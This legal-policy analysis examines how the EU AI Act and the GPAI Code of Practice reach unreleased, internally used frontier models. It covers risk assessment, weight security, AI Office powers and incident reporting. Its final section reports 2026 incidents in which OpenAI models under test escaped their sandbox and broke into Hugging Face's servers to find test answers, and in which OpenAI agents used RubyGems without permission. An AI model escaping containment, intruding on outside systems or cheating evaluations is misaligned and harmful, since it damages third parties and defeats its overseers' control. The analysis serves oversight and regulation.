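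The full assessment is much more demanding. The company has to identify the systemic risks, analyse each one with state-of-the-art evaluations, decide whether they are acceptable and add safeguards if not. Independent outside evaluators normally have to test the model too, unless it is no riskier than an earlier safe model or the company can't find anyone qualified. For most risks, Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for an evaluation team.

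Signatories promise to do all this "at least before placing the model on the market". A company can therefore read Measure 1.2 as letting its staff use a model for months before any outside evaluator sees it.

Appendix 1.3 affects what the company looks for in these assessments. Its list of possible sources of systemic risk includes "capabilities to automate AI research and development" and the ability to self-improve. Pistillo reads the chapter as implicitly referring to internal deployment for AI research. The list covers sources of risk rather than the risks themselves, and does not by itself require a company to do anything. But signatories also promise to treat loss of control as a systemic risk for every model, and the chapter's description of that risk includes models "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". Most of that work happens inside AI companies, so a signatory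 that assessed only what its customers might do with a model would miss part of the risk.

### Going ahead only if the risks are acceptable

Measure 4.2 has the strongest wording on internal models. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model's development, its supply on the market or its "use" only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The chapter's glossary defines "use" as use "by the Signatory or other actors", so the promise covers use by a company's own engineers.

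If the risks are unacceptable, or look likely to become so soon, the company has to take appropriate measures before it proceeds. The listed measures are keeping the model off the market or restricting its supply, adding safeguards, and assessing the risks again. Pausing training and cutting off staff access to the model are not listed, although either could be "appropriate" in a serious case. A company would struggle to claim that it had stopped proceeding with "use" if hundreds of its engineers were still using the model.

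The promise is also only as strict as the signatory's own criteria. A signatory divides each main risk into tiers, mostly by capability, with at least one tier above the model's current level. It then explains why staying within its criteria keeps the risk acceptable, including a safety margin for problems such as tests that underestimate the model. The AI Office sees this reasoning but does not approve it in advance. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders, which complains that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and evaluation results.

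Measures 1.2 and 4.2 do not fit together well. Under Measure 4.2, a company may start using a model internally only if it finds the risks acceptable, and under Measure 4.1 that finding must take into account the company's risk identification and analysis. Yet Measure 1.2 doesn't expressly require the full process until release. A signatory could argue that the lighter evaluations are enough for internal use. The AI Office could reply that Measure 4.1 makes no exception for internal use, and that "at least before" market placement in Measure 1.2 sets only a deadline for the full process. The AI Office seems to have the better argument on the wording, but a company that followed the timetable in Measure 1.2 would have a reasonable excuse.

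### Security for the weights

The security promises probably add the most for models that a company never sells. The Act's own cybersecurity duty probably never applies to a model that its developer shelves before release. Commitment 6 of the code, as worded, does apply to such a model, because it covers the whole lifecycle and lasts until the weights are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted".

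The code of practice sets a minimum level of attacker that the company has to plan for. This is a group comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with good infrastructure but no existing access to the company. The company also has to consider insiders and any other attackers it expects. The fixed minimum does not include foreign intelligence services, but a company with one of the world's most capable models would find it hard to argue that it doesn't expect them.

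Appendix 4 lists specific measures for "unreleased model parameters". The phrase seems to mean any weights that the company hasn't published, so it includes those of models already on sale through an API. Among other things, the company should:

- keep a register of every device and location that stores a copy
- encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security
- require multi-factor authentication, and check at least every six months who has access
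- run background checks on staff who could read or change the weights
- isolate models in sandboxes, to make it harder for a model to copy itself out.

The last of these treats the model itself as a possible insider threat, which makes sense if the company lets an agent work on the company's code and servers. A signatory can replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and it can phase the measures in as the model becomes more capable.

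The one exemption is that Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exempts many older internal models, but not the frontier models that matter most here.

### Reports on how models develop other models

The AI Office learns about a particular model mainly through the Model Report that the company sends it under Commitment 7. Under Measure 7.1, the report describes how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". It also covers versions that the company uses but doesn't sell.

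Under Measure 7.3, the company describes in general terms the techniques and assets it plans to use to improve the model over the following six months, and whether these include "other AI models and/or AI systems". It also describes how future versions and more advanced models may differ from its current ones. Under Measure 7.5, it adds anything that materially changes the general risk picture, such as a training method that makes models much more capable for the same compute.

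Some of this information about internal use is quite sensitive, but the company must provide it only because it is placing a model on the market. The report is due by the day of release, so if the company never releases a model, it never has to report on it. A report on another model may still mention the unreleased model if the company plans to use it to improve the one it sells.

The safety framework is a second, less specific source. Signatories write it for the models they are "developing, making available on the market, and/or using". In it, they must estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. Because the measure refers to having such a model rather than releasing it, the estimate should include internal models. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, so a vague forecast would probably satisfy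 the measure.

### Can a signature create a duty for a model outside the Act?

The main argument against the code covering models outside the Act's scope is that companies use it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55, and a company with no obligations under those articles for a model has no compliance to show. Every commitment in the safety chapter cites Article 55(1) as its legal text. Kwon and Casper conclude that the code applies only to models already within the Act's scope.

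The chapter's definitions might exclude a model that nobody has placed on the market. "Model" means a systemic-risk model, and where the Act defines a term, the Act's definition "shall prevail". The exclusion in Article 3(63) for models in research and development would then carry over into the code.

If this last point were right, however, the evaluations during development would never apply to a new model, and neither would the deadline for having a framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission. The measures would cover development only for new versions of models already on the market. The code was clearly meant to cover more than that, so the chapter has to apply at least to new models that a company is preparing to release.

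The case for a broader reading rests partly on the word "use", which the measures list separately from making a model available on the market. The glossary expressly includes use by the signatory. Recital (i) also calls for "purposive interpretation focused on systemic risk assessment and mitigation", and the risks of an internal model don't depend on whether the company plans to sell it.

The Commission accepts that a company can promise more than the Act requires. Under Article 56(7), a provider whose models pose no systemic risk may sign up to the commitments for providers whose models do. In April 2026 a Commission spokesman also referred to Anthropic's commitment to the code when he discussed risks from Mythos, which the company had not offered in Europe.

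None of this evidence is conclusive. A company normally uses the models it sells, so "use by the Signatory" still has a meaning if the chapter covers only models that are on the market or on their way there. The European Commission expects a provider without systemic-risk models to specify which of its models it will apply the safety chapter to, which suggests that signatories must expressly choose to extend their promises beyond the Act. A spokesman's remark also does not settle what the signatories agreed to.

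The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives some idea of how officials might interpret the code. It interprets Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, by its wording, context and purpose, much as a court would interpret legislation. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect.

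Under the same methods, the wording of Measure 4.2 favours a broad reading for internal use. So does *effet utile*, because a promise about internal use achieves little if it starts only at launch. The context, namely the definitions and the references to Article 55, favours a narrow reading. The purpose can support either reading, because the chapter aims to reduce systemic risk, but its stated objectives are to help providers comply with the Act and to help the AI Office check that they do.

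The promises probably cover a model from the start of its development if the signatory intends to release it in the EU. They may also cover a model that the signatory will only use internally or sell outside the EU, but the argument for this is weaker. It is strongest for the security measures, which last until the model is deleted and don't depend on a release.

Even the broad reading only determines what the company has promised. The Commission can fine providers for breaching the Act, but signing the code doesn't make a company the provider of a model it has never placed on the market. The safety chapter has no provisions on damages or courts, and a signatory can leave at any time, even the day before it starts using a model internally. Both points weaken the argument that the signature is a contract because the person who signs must be able to bind the company.

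The signatories and the AI Office could agree on how to read the promise without going to court. They have a Signatory Taskforce for applying the code consistently, chaired by the AI Office, that first met on 30 January 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*). An agreed reading would make the promise clearer but not enforceable.

### What happens if a signatory breaks its promise

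If the Act covers the model, breaking the code isn't in itself a breach of the Act, because a provider can comply by other adequate means. A company that skipped a promised evaluation but ran an equally good one may not have broken the law. It has to prove that its own measures are adequate, for instance by analysing the gaps between them and the code's. The European Commission warns in its guidelines that companies outside the code may get more requests for information and for access to their models. If the company has also breached Article 55, it can't cite the part of the code it broke as a reason for a smaller fine.

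If a signatory runs no evaluations while developing a model for the EU market, the AI Office probably can't penalise it at the time. After the release, the company has to show that it has dealt with risks from development, and it can no longer do this by saying that it followed the code.

If the Act never covers a model, a signatory that breaks its promises about that model faces no fine and has no compliance with the Act to lose. But the breach can still harm its dealings with the AI Office over its other models. For example, a signatory may deliver a Model Report up to 15 business days late to launch sooner, but only if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. A company that had secretly broken its promises about an internal model might lose that flexibility for its next product. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, signatories that had not yet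 implemented every measure got the benefit of the doubt only until August 2026.

A breach can damage a signatory's reputation only if somebody finds out about it. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. News of a breach involving an internal model would most likely come from an employee. The chapter treats not retaliating against staff who report systemic risks to the authorities as a sign of a healthy risk culture. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office now has a whistleblower tool.

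Consumer law might also offer a narrow way to enforce these promises. Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a company can mislead consumers by advertising that it follows a code of conduct and then breaking a firm, verifiable commitment in it. The breach must also be likely to affect what consumers buy, which would be difficult to show for a promise about a model they have never been able to use.

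### Six months of internal use

Suppose a Californian signatory already sells a systemic-risk model in the EU. The company plans a new model from a separate pre-training run, and only staff in San Francisco will use it before its release. The company last updated its report on the older model on 1 March 2027.

- 1 February 2027: the company finishes its estimate of the training compute, which is well above 10^25 operations. It plans an EU release, so it has until 15 February to notify the Commission. The AI Office then knows the estimate and the method behind it.
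- 15 March: this is the deadline for having a framework that takes the new model into account, if the company notified on the last possible day. The company already has a framework. If it changes it, it gives the AI Office the new version within five business days.
- February to May: the company trains the model and runs lighter evaluations at its own trigger points. No measure requires it to send the results to the AI Office at this stage. The Commission's guidelines encourage informal contact during training, so the AI Office may hear more if the company is willing.
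- 1 June: engineers start using the model to write code and run experiments. Under Measure 4.2, the company should already have found the risks acceptable. It doesn't have to tell the AI Office that internal use has begun.
- 1 September: an update on the *older* model is due, because the company has to update the reports on its most capable marketed models at least every six months. If it plans to use the new model to improve the older one, the update should mention this in general terms. But the company can skip the update if the older model's capabilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed since March.
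- 1 December: the company releases the new model in the EU. By now it has done the full assessment, normally with outside evaluators, and the AI Office receives the Model Report, including a description of how staff have used the model since June. If the company uses the 15-day extension, the full report arrives by 22 December, with an interim one at launch that explains why the company considers the risks acceptable.

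So the AI Office may have known since February that the model was coming, but it might not learn what the model could do, or that engineers had relied on it for half a year, until the day customers got it. The office could get an earlier warning if a serious incident occurred, because signatories promise to report such incidents within days. American national security law might also require the company to leave some details out of the report.

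**The company never releases the model.** The company might instead train the model purely as an automated researcher, with no intention of ever selling it. On the most plausible reading of Article 52, it doesn't have to notify the Commission. Without a release, neither the Model Report nor the full assessment on the timetable in Measure 1.2 ever falls due. If the broad reading of the code is right, the company should still run the lighter evaluations, decide whether the risks of internal use are acceptable, and secure the weights. It would keep the records itself.

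The AI Office might then learn about the model only from the forecast in the framework or a line in the next report on the older model. In that line, the company could say that it will use "other AI models" to develop its product further, without naming the model or giving its test results. If the company had no systemic-risk model on the EU market, it would not submit that report either.

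## What can the AI Office demand about an unreleased model, and what can it only ask for?

The AI Office can probably demand information about an unreleased model if it needs it to check a model that the same company sells in the EU, or to find out whether the company has duties for the unreleased model. It can demand access to the unreleased model itself if that model counts as a version of one already on sale. Otherwise it can only ask, and a developer that sells no models in the EU can refuse without risking a fine.

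The Act gives some of these powers to the Commission and others to the AI Office, but the difference is small because the AI Office is part of the Commission. The July 2026 amendment did not change the powers over models in Articles 88 to 94 or the fines in Article 101, but it added separate powers over AI systems, which could matter for internal use.

### Monitoring, alerts and designation

Under Article 88, the Commission alone enforces Chapter V. National market surveillance authorities can ask it to use its powers when their own work requires this, according to Springlex's copy of the article. The AI Office can also investigate on its own initiative under recital 162.

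Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor whether providers of general-purpose AI models comply with the Act, "including their adherence to approved codes of practice" (Future of Life Institute's *Article 89*). The wording doesn't mention a particular model or require one to be on the market. Since some of the code's commitments cover models in development, the AI Office may look into how a signatory is keeping them, but the article doesn't empower it to force an answer.

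Companies that build products on another company's model can complain to the Commission about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, through a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Nobody outside the developer builds on a purely internal model, so no such complaint can arise, but an employee could still use the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

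The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. Neither ground requires the model to be on the market. A majority of the panel's members, currently at least 31 of 60, must agree to the alert under the rules in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The alert must also give a point of contact at the model's provider, so the drafters assumed that the model would have a provider.

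After an alert, the Commission may use its other powers to assess the matter, but those powers still apply only to providers.

The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic-risk model under Articles 51 and 52. The criteria it mentions in its questions and answers include a model's evaluated capabilities and access to tools, which an internal model could easily meet, and its number of users, which fits a marketed model better. This wording seems to allow the Commission to designate an unreleased model, unless the research exclusion in Article 3(63) applies. Designation would achieve little, though, because it classifies the model without making its developer a provider.

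### Requests for information and access

Article 91(1) lets the Commission request two kinds of information, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 91*. It can ask for the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, which presupposes that those duties apply. More broadly, it can ask for any additional information it needs to assess "compliance of the provider with this Regulation". The Commission must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. It can also request information on behalf of the scientific panel.

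The AI Office can go further and evaluate a model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for this:

- The AI Office wants to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, and the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient.
- It wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level from systemic-risk models, in particular after an alert from the panel. Here it doesn't need to suspect a breach.

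Article 92 doesn't specify whether a model must already be on the market before the Commission can evaluate it. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models "before release", but whether that is true depends on who counts as a provider.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for using this power. Where the power applies, the Commission can request the model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and can require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. These rules have applied since 10 August 2026.

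The rule on employee-level access concerns how deeply evaluators can examine the model they are evaluating. It doesn't entitle them to every model that employees can use, which often includes internal models that customers can't use.

### Who is the provider of an unreleased model?

All these powers apply to a "provider". The Act's definition, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of Article 91, is someone who develops a model "and places it on the market". So the Commission can demand that a company say whether it has placed a model on the market only if the company has already done so.

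Suppose a company sells Model A in the EU and uses Model B, from a separate pre-training run, only in San Francisco. Model B's status under the Act can be read in two ways.

If provider status attaches to each model separately, the company is the provider of model A only. Articles 91 and 92 support this reading because they refer to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". Chapter V also supports it, because a company's duties under that chapter apply model by model.

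**Provider status attaches to the company.** On this reading, once a company sells model A, it is a provider and must also answer questions about model B. The best support is the second half of Article 91(1), which concerns the *provider's* compliance rather than a model's. The AI Office's director seemed to assume this reading when she spoke to the European Parliament about jurisdiction over Anthropic.

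The choice between these readings matters less than it seems. A broad reading of provider status affects who has to answer, but under either reading the Commission can only demand information that is necessary for assessing compliance. If the company has no duties for Model B, B's test results usually won't help the Commission assess whether the company complies with the Act.

The most defensible position is that a company with one model on the EU market must answer questions about another if the answers bear on its duties for the first or would show whether it has duties for the second. The second ground is more contestable. Without it, though, a company could block a question simply by denying the fact that the question was meant to establish, and the Commission would have trouble enforcing Chapter V against anyone who kept quiet.

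The Commission would have to explain why it needed the information. In *HeidelbergCement*, a 2016 competition case, the Court of Justice annulled a request for information because the Commission had described its suspicions too vaguely. A request for "all information on unreleased models" would be open to a similar challenge.

The AI Office would find it harder to justify demanding access to Model B. Article 92 provides for evaluations of "the general-purpose AI model concerned", so the fact that the company provides Model A doesn't help the Office much. Without a suspected breach, the Office can evaluate only systemic-risk models, and Article 3(63) may mean that Model B isn't yet a general-purpose AI model.

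The position changes if B comes from the same large pre-training run as A. The European Commission treats the two as one model that is already on the market, so in its view it can ask for access to a version no customer has used. This is probably the AI Office's strongest power over unreleased models, because companies often develop many versions from one base. But the power depends on guidelines that don't bind the courts.

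Neither reading of provider status helps the Commission demand information from a developer that sells no models in the EU. The Commission could still write to the developer, and could call the letter a formal request if it suspected that the developer had supplied a model in the EU. But to fine the developer for not answering, the Commission would have to prove that the developer was a provider. It might not know whether this was true, although the developer would.

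### What questions about one model can reveal about another

The Commission could learn a good deal about Model B by asking about Model A. Suppose it sends the company these six questions:

1. *Did Model B produce training data for Model A, or grade its answers during training?* The company has to answer. It must document how it trained A, and B was part of the process.
2. *Can agents that run on Model B reach the servers that store Model A's weights?* It has to answer this too, because Article 55(1)(d) requires it to protect A and A's physical infrastructure.
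3. *Do staff in the EU use Model B, and does any service you sell in the EU depend on it?* It probably has to answer, since under recital 97 and the guidelines these facts may determine whether B is on the market.
4. *Do you plan to release Model B in the EU?* Again it probably has to answer, because the plan determines whether the company should have notified the Commission under Article 52.
5. *How good is Model B at finding and exploiting software flaws?* The company can probably refuse if B is kept well away from A. If B can reach A's servers, the question is much harder to refuse, because B's hacking skills are then relevant to whether A is secure.
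6. *Will you give us access to Model B?* The company can probably refuse.

The first two questions show why an internal model is hard to keep out of an investigation entirely. If an internal model helped to train, test or guard the product, an honest account of the product has to include it. Similarly, a company that runs both models on one cluster can't fully describe the security of one without saying something about the other.

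The company can still keep its answers narrow. It could say that "an internal model" generated part of the training data without giving the model's size or test results, and leave the Commission to show why it needs more. But it can't leave out anything the question clearly covers, because the Commission can fine a provider for an incomplete answer as well as a false one.

### Restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model

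Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request three kinds of measures from providers:

- Point (a): measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54.
- Point (b): measures to mitigate risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level.
- Point (c): restricting the model's supply on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

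The word "request" is milder than the power, because the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply.

Point (a) leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching Article 55, but to make the provider reduce a systemic risk, it normally has to evaluate the model first and then use point (b). Point (b) is also the only point that could reach a model's use inside the company. The measures could include giving fewer staff access or protecting the weights better, neither of which involves selling the model. But the Commission probably can't demand access to a purely internal model, so it may be unable to carry out the evaluation it needs first.

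The Commission might be able to influence how a company uses an unreleased model by addressing risks from a model already on sale. If an evaluation of Model A, which is on sale, showed that internal agents running on the unreleased Model B could copy A's weights, the Commission could ask the company to restrict those agents. This would mitigate a risk from A, even though the company would have to change how it used B.

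The three measures in point (c), restricting supply, withdrawal and recall, presuppose a market. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market (Article 3(17)), and recall means getting back or disabling a system that deployers already have (Article 3(16)). If the same meanings apply to models, a model that only its developer has cannot be recalled, and withdrawing it could at most mean cancelling a planned release. Restricting supply makes a little more sense, since the Commission could ask a company not to launch the model in the EU. None of the three terms naturally covers an order to stop using a model internally, halt its training or delete it.

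The Commission also can't withdraw a model from the EU market if the company never released it there, and nothing in Article 93 suggests that it could order the company to stop selling the model elsewhere, such as in Japan.

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation adds a power that isn't in the Act itself. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It must show a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a *prima facie* infringement of the Act. A company has few duties it could infringe before a first launch, so the infringement would most likely be a failure to notify the Commission.

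A company might also challenge the Commission's power to block a launch through an interim measure before any proceedings have begun. The Act authorised the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and for proceedings that could lead to a fine, and this power seems to go beyond such arrangements. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's supply. Even if the interim measure were valid, Article 101 does not list disobeying one as a separate ground for a fine.

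### Binding commitments

Under Article 93(3), a provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments to mitigate a systemic risk at EU level, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

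Commitments may be the most realistic way to get enforceable limits on an internal model. A company under pressure over a model on sale could promise to test an internal model before giving it to staff, or to let the AI Office examine it. The Commission might not be able to order either step, but the company would have agreed to them. The company has little reason to offer commitments unless the Commission has a credible case about the model on sale.

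It is less clear what happens if the company breaks such a commitment. The implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen proceedings, but Article 101 doesn't list a broken commitment as a ground for a fine. Article 75c, part of the new rules on AI systems, does list it, so the omission for models may matter.

### What refusing can cost

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million.

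Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for breaching the Act, ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer, refusing access for an evaluation and failing to carry out a measure under Article 93. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for ignoring requests and refusing access, which would be €200 million in this example. Article 101 has no such lower tier. These figures match Article 99(5), which covers misleading information about AI systems.

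A company that refuses to answer questions about Model B is therefore taking a large risk on a point of law that no court has decided. But before fining the company, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company with a reasonable argument that it isn't B's provider would probably be fined far less than the maximum, if at all.

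The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct or, if the conduct is continuing, up to five years after it ends. Certain steps, such as a request for information, restart this period, but it normally can't exceed ten years in total.

### Inspecting the system instead of the model

The July 2026 amendment gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems than it has over models. The new Article 75 makes the Office the only supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model. According to recital 31, this now includes cases where one company in a group develops the model and another develops the system. The exceptions include systems in regulated products and some used by the police or the courts.

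These powers could reach some internal models indirectly. If staff in Dublin use a coding agent that runs on Model B, the company has probably put an AI system into service in the EU. That makes it the provider of the *system*, even if nobody has placed the model on the market, so the circularity largely disappears. Under Article 75a, the AI Office can then:

- order the company to give it access to the system and explain how it works
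- require it to keep relevant data and documents
- enter its business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff there.

The Act lets the AI Office inspect premises when it enforces the rules on AI systems, but not when it enforces the rules on models. For systems, the Office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income per day on a company that resists. For a company with an annual income of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day.

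The AI Office can use these powers only to enforce duties that apply to systems, and few of those duties apply to an ordinary coding agent. It might want to check that the agent isn't doing something the Act treats as high-risk, such as evaluating employees' performance. But if it inspected the Dublin office mainly to learn how capable Model B was, the company could object that this was a misuse of the power.

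The AI Office could still use information from a proper inspection to apply Chapter V later, because Article 75a(8) limits its use to "the purpose of this Regulation", and Chapter V is part of that regulation. An inspection in Dublin might therefore produce evidence that the company had placed Model B on the market under recital 97. The company could avoid this by keeping the agent out of its EU offices, since the power to enter premises applies only inside the EU.

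### Structured and informal dialogue

The Commission uses the word "dialogue" for two different things. One is the structured dialogue in Articles 91, 92 and 93, an optional step before a request for information, a request for access or a measure. Before requesting access, for example, the AI Office may discuss the provider's internal testing, safeguards and procedures with it, but it can also send the formal request straight away.

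*Technical compliance dialogues* are informal and don't appear in those articles. The AI Office calls them "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission's published answer on the start of enforcement. The Office held these dialogues with providers in the year before August 2026 and plans to continue and perhaps intensify them. It may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not sufficient.

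| Type of contact | What it can produce | Can a company refuse? | Price of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal compliance dialogue | Explanations, test results or voluntary access, for any model | Yes | No fine, but a formal request may follow |
| Structured dialogue | Information on testing and safeguards, and before a measure, commitments that can become binding | Yes | No fine, but a formal request or measure may follow |
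| Request for information | Documents and answers necessary to assess compliance | Only if it isn't a provider or the request is unlawful | Up to 3% of turnover |
| Request for access | Use of the model, possibly including its weights | On the same grounds | Up to 3% of turnover |

An invitation to a structured dialogue also restarts the five-year period for imposing a fine. The implementing regulation doesn't list informal talks among the steps that do this, although the list isn't exhaustive.

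Informal dialogue lets the AI Office and a company discuss an unreleased model without first settling whether the company is a provider. The meetings about Mythos began this way, when the Commission could not yet have compelled Anthropic to attend. The AI Office can't check much of what it hears in such meetings, though. A misleading answer to a formal request can lead to a fine, but Article 101 probably doesn't cover a misleading remark in an informal meeting, because the rule on false information applies to information requested under Article 91.

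A company that also sells models in the EU has good reasons to be honest with the AI Office anyway. It will deal with the Office for years, and if it refuses to discuss an internal model, the Office may seek much of the same information through a formal request about its products. Neither reason applies to a developer with no EU business.

### The first months of enforcement

By 26 August 2026, the Commission had already used its new powers to send requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) describes the requests as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

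Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that some of the requests concerned safety and security and others copyright and transparency, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which draws on reports by several news agencies. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* adds that the Commission asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, how they follow up on the evaluators' recommendations and how they monitor models after release.

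The question about theft by AI systems is the most likely to reveal facts about unreleased models. The AI systems with the most access to a company's model weights are usually its own agents, and some of these may run on models it hasn't released. To answer fully, the company would have to explain what those agents can access, even though the question is about protecting the models it sells.

Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. According to the news report *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, the Commission confirmed that it was in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about the cybersecurity risks of their models but did not disclose whether either had received a formal request. If neither had, the first requests missed two of the companies most likely to have very capable unreleased models, and the AI Office was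 relying on talks that either company could leave.

The Commission's public tone sharpened in September after incidents involving OpenAI's agents. On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. The Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU, and the threat of a recall would have meant very little for any version that wasn't.

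The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in its evaluation unit. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, gives a similar figure for all of the office's AI safety staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The amended Act requires the AI Office to have "adequate resources", subject to the EU's budget procedure, but also gives it more AI systems to supervise.

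The AI Office can get outside help, including from the 60 members of the scientific panel. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The implementing regulation lets the Commission hire independent experts for evaluations, but it has to consider any contracts they had with AI providers in the past year. This may rule out some of the people who know frontier models best.

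Critics have also worried that the AI Office would move too slowly. In May, Christoph warned that relying on informal engagement could strain the office's credibility and pointed to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect for the largest platforms, though none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

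The Commission says that informal talks are the normal first step and that its formal powers are ready if the talks fail. When a journalist asked in September whether the Act gave the Commission the means to respond to the incidents, Regnier replied that the Act was "fully enforced" and no longer just "a set of rules on paper". The August requests partly support him, since Christoph had suggested early requests as a sign of seriousness. But Christoph meant requests to all the code's signatories, including those already talking to the AI Office.

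## How were the rules applied when models under test broke into outside systems in 2026?

The duty to report serious incidents probably applied to the best-known case, a break-in at the company Hugging Face in July 2026, but mainly because one of the two OpenAI models involved was also a product. The Commission's legal position would be much weaker if OpenAI's unreleased research model had acted alone. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly sent formal questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, which had a similar case, but it had not announced that either company had broken the rules.

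### What a provider has to report

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of systemic-risk models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Providers report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025.

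The duty falls on providers of models, but Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. This mismatch matters less for agents, because the European Commission states in its answers to common questions that an AI agent will typically count as an AI system. A model without tools or connections would also be very unlikely to break into another company's servers.

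The definition doesn't require the system to be on the market. Recital 115 also calls for a report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", so the legislature had incidents during development in mind. But the recital, like the article, puts the duty on the model's provider.

The code of practice adds deadlines for signatories, which run from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

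- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The initial report can be brief. The signatory then updates it at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

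Cybersecurity breaches are not among the four harms in Article 3(49). If an agent breaks into a company and copies some files without doing much damage, the code sets a five-day deadline for reporting it, but the Act may not require a report at all. A signatory could point out that the Act's definitions prevail over the code's. The AI Office could answer that the deadline would be almost pointless if a breach counted only when it also caused one of the four harms.

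### The incidents

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents first gained access to Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents. OpenAI linked them to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

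The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team saw models reaching the internet, and that staff decided not to stop the evaluation after another alert on 27 June.

Most of the other known cases also came from tests or training:

- **RubyGems, May.** OpenAI agents used this registry of software packages without permission. The registry's security team reported an attack on 12 May, but nobody publicly connected it to OpenAI until September. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, credits the discovery to the outside researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site, but said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws.
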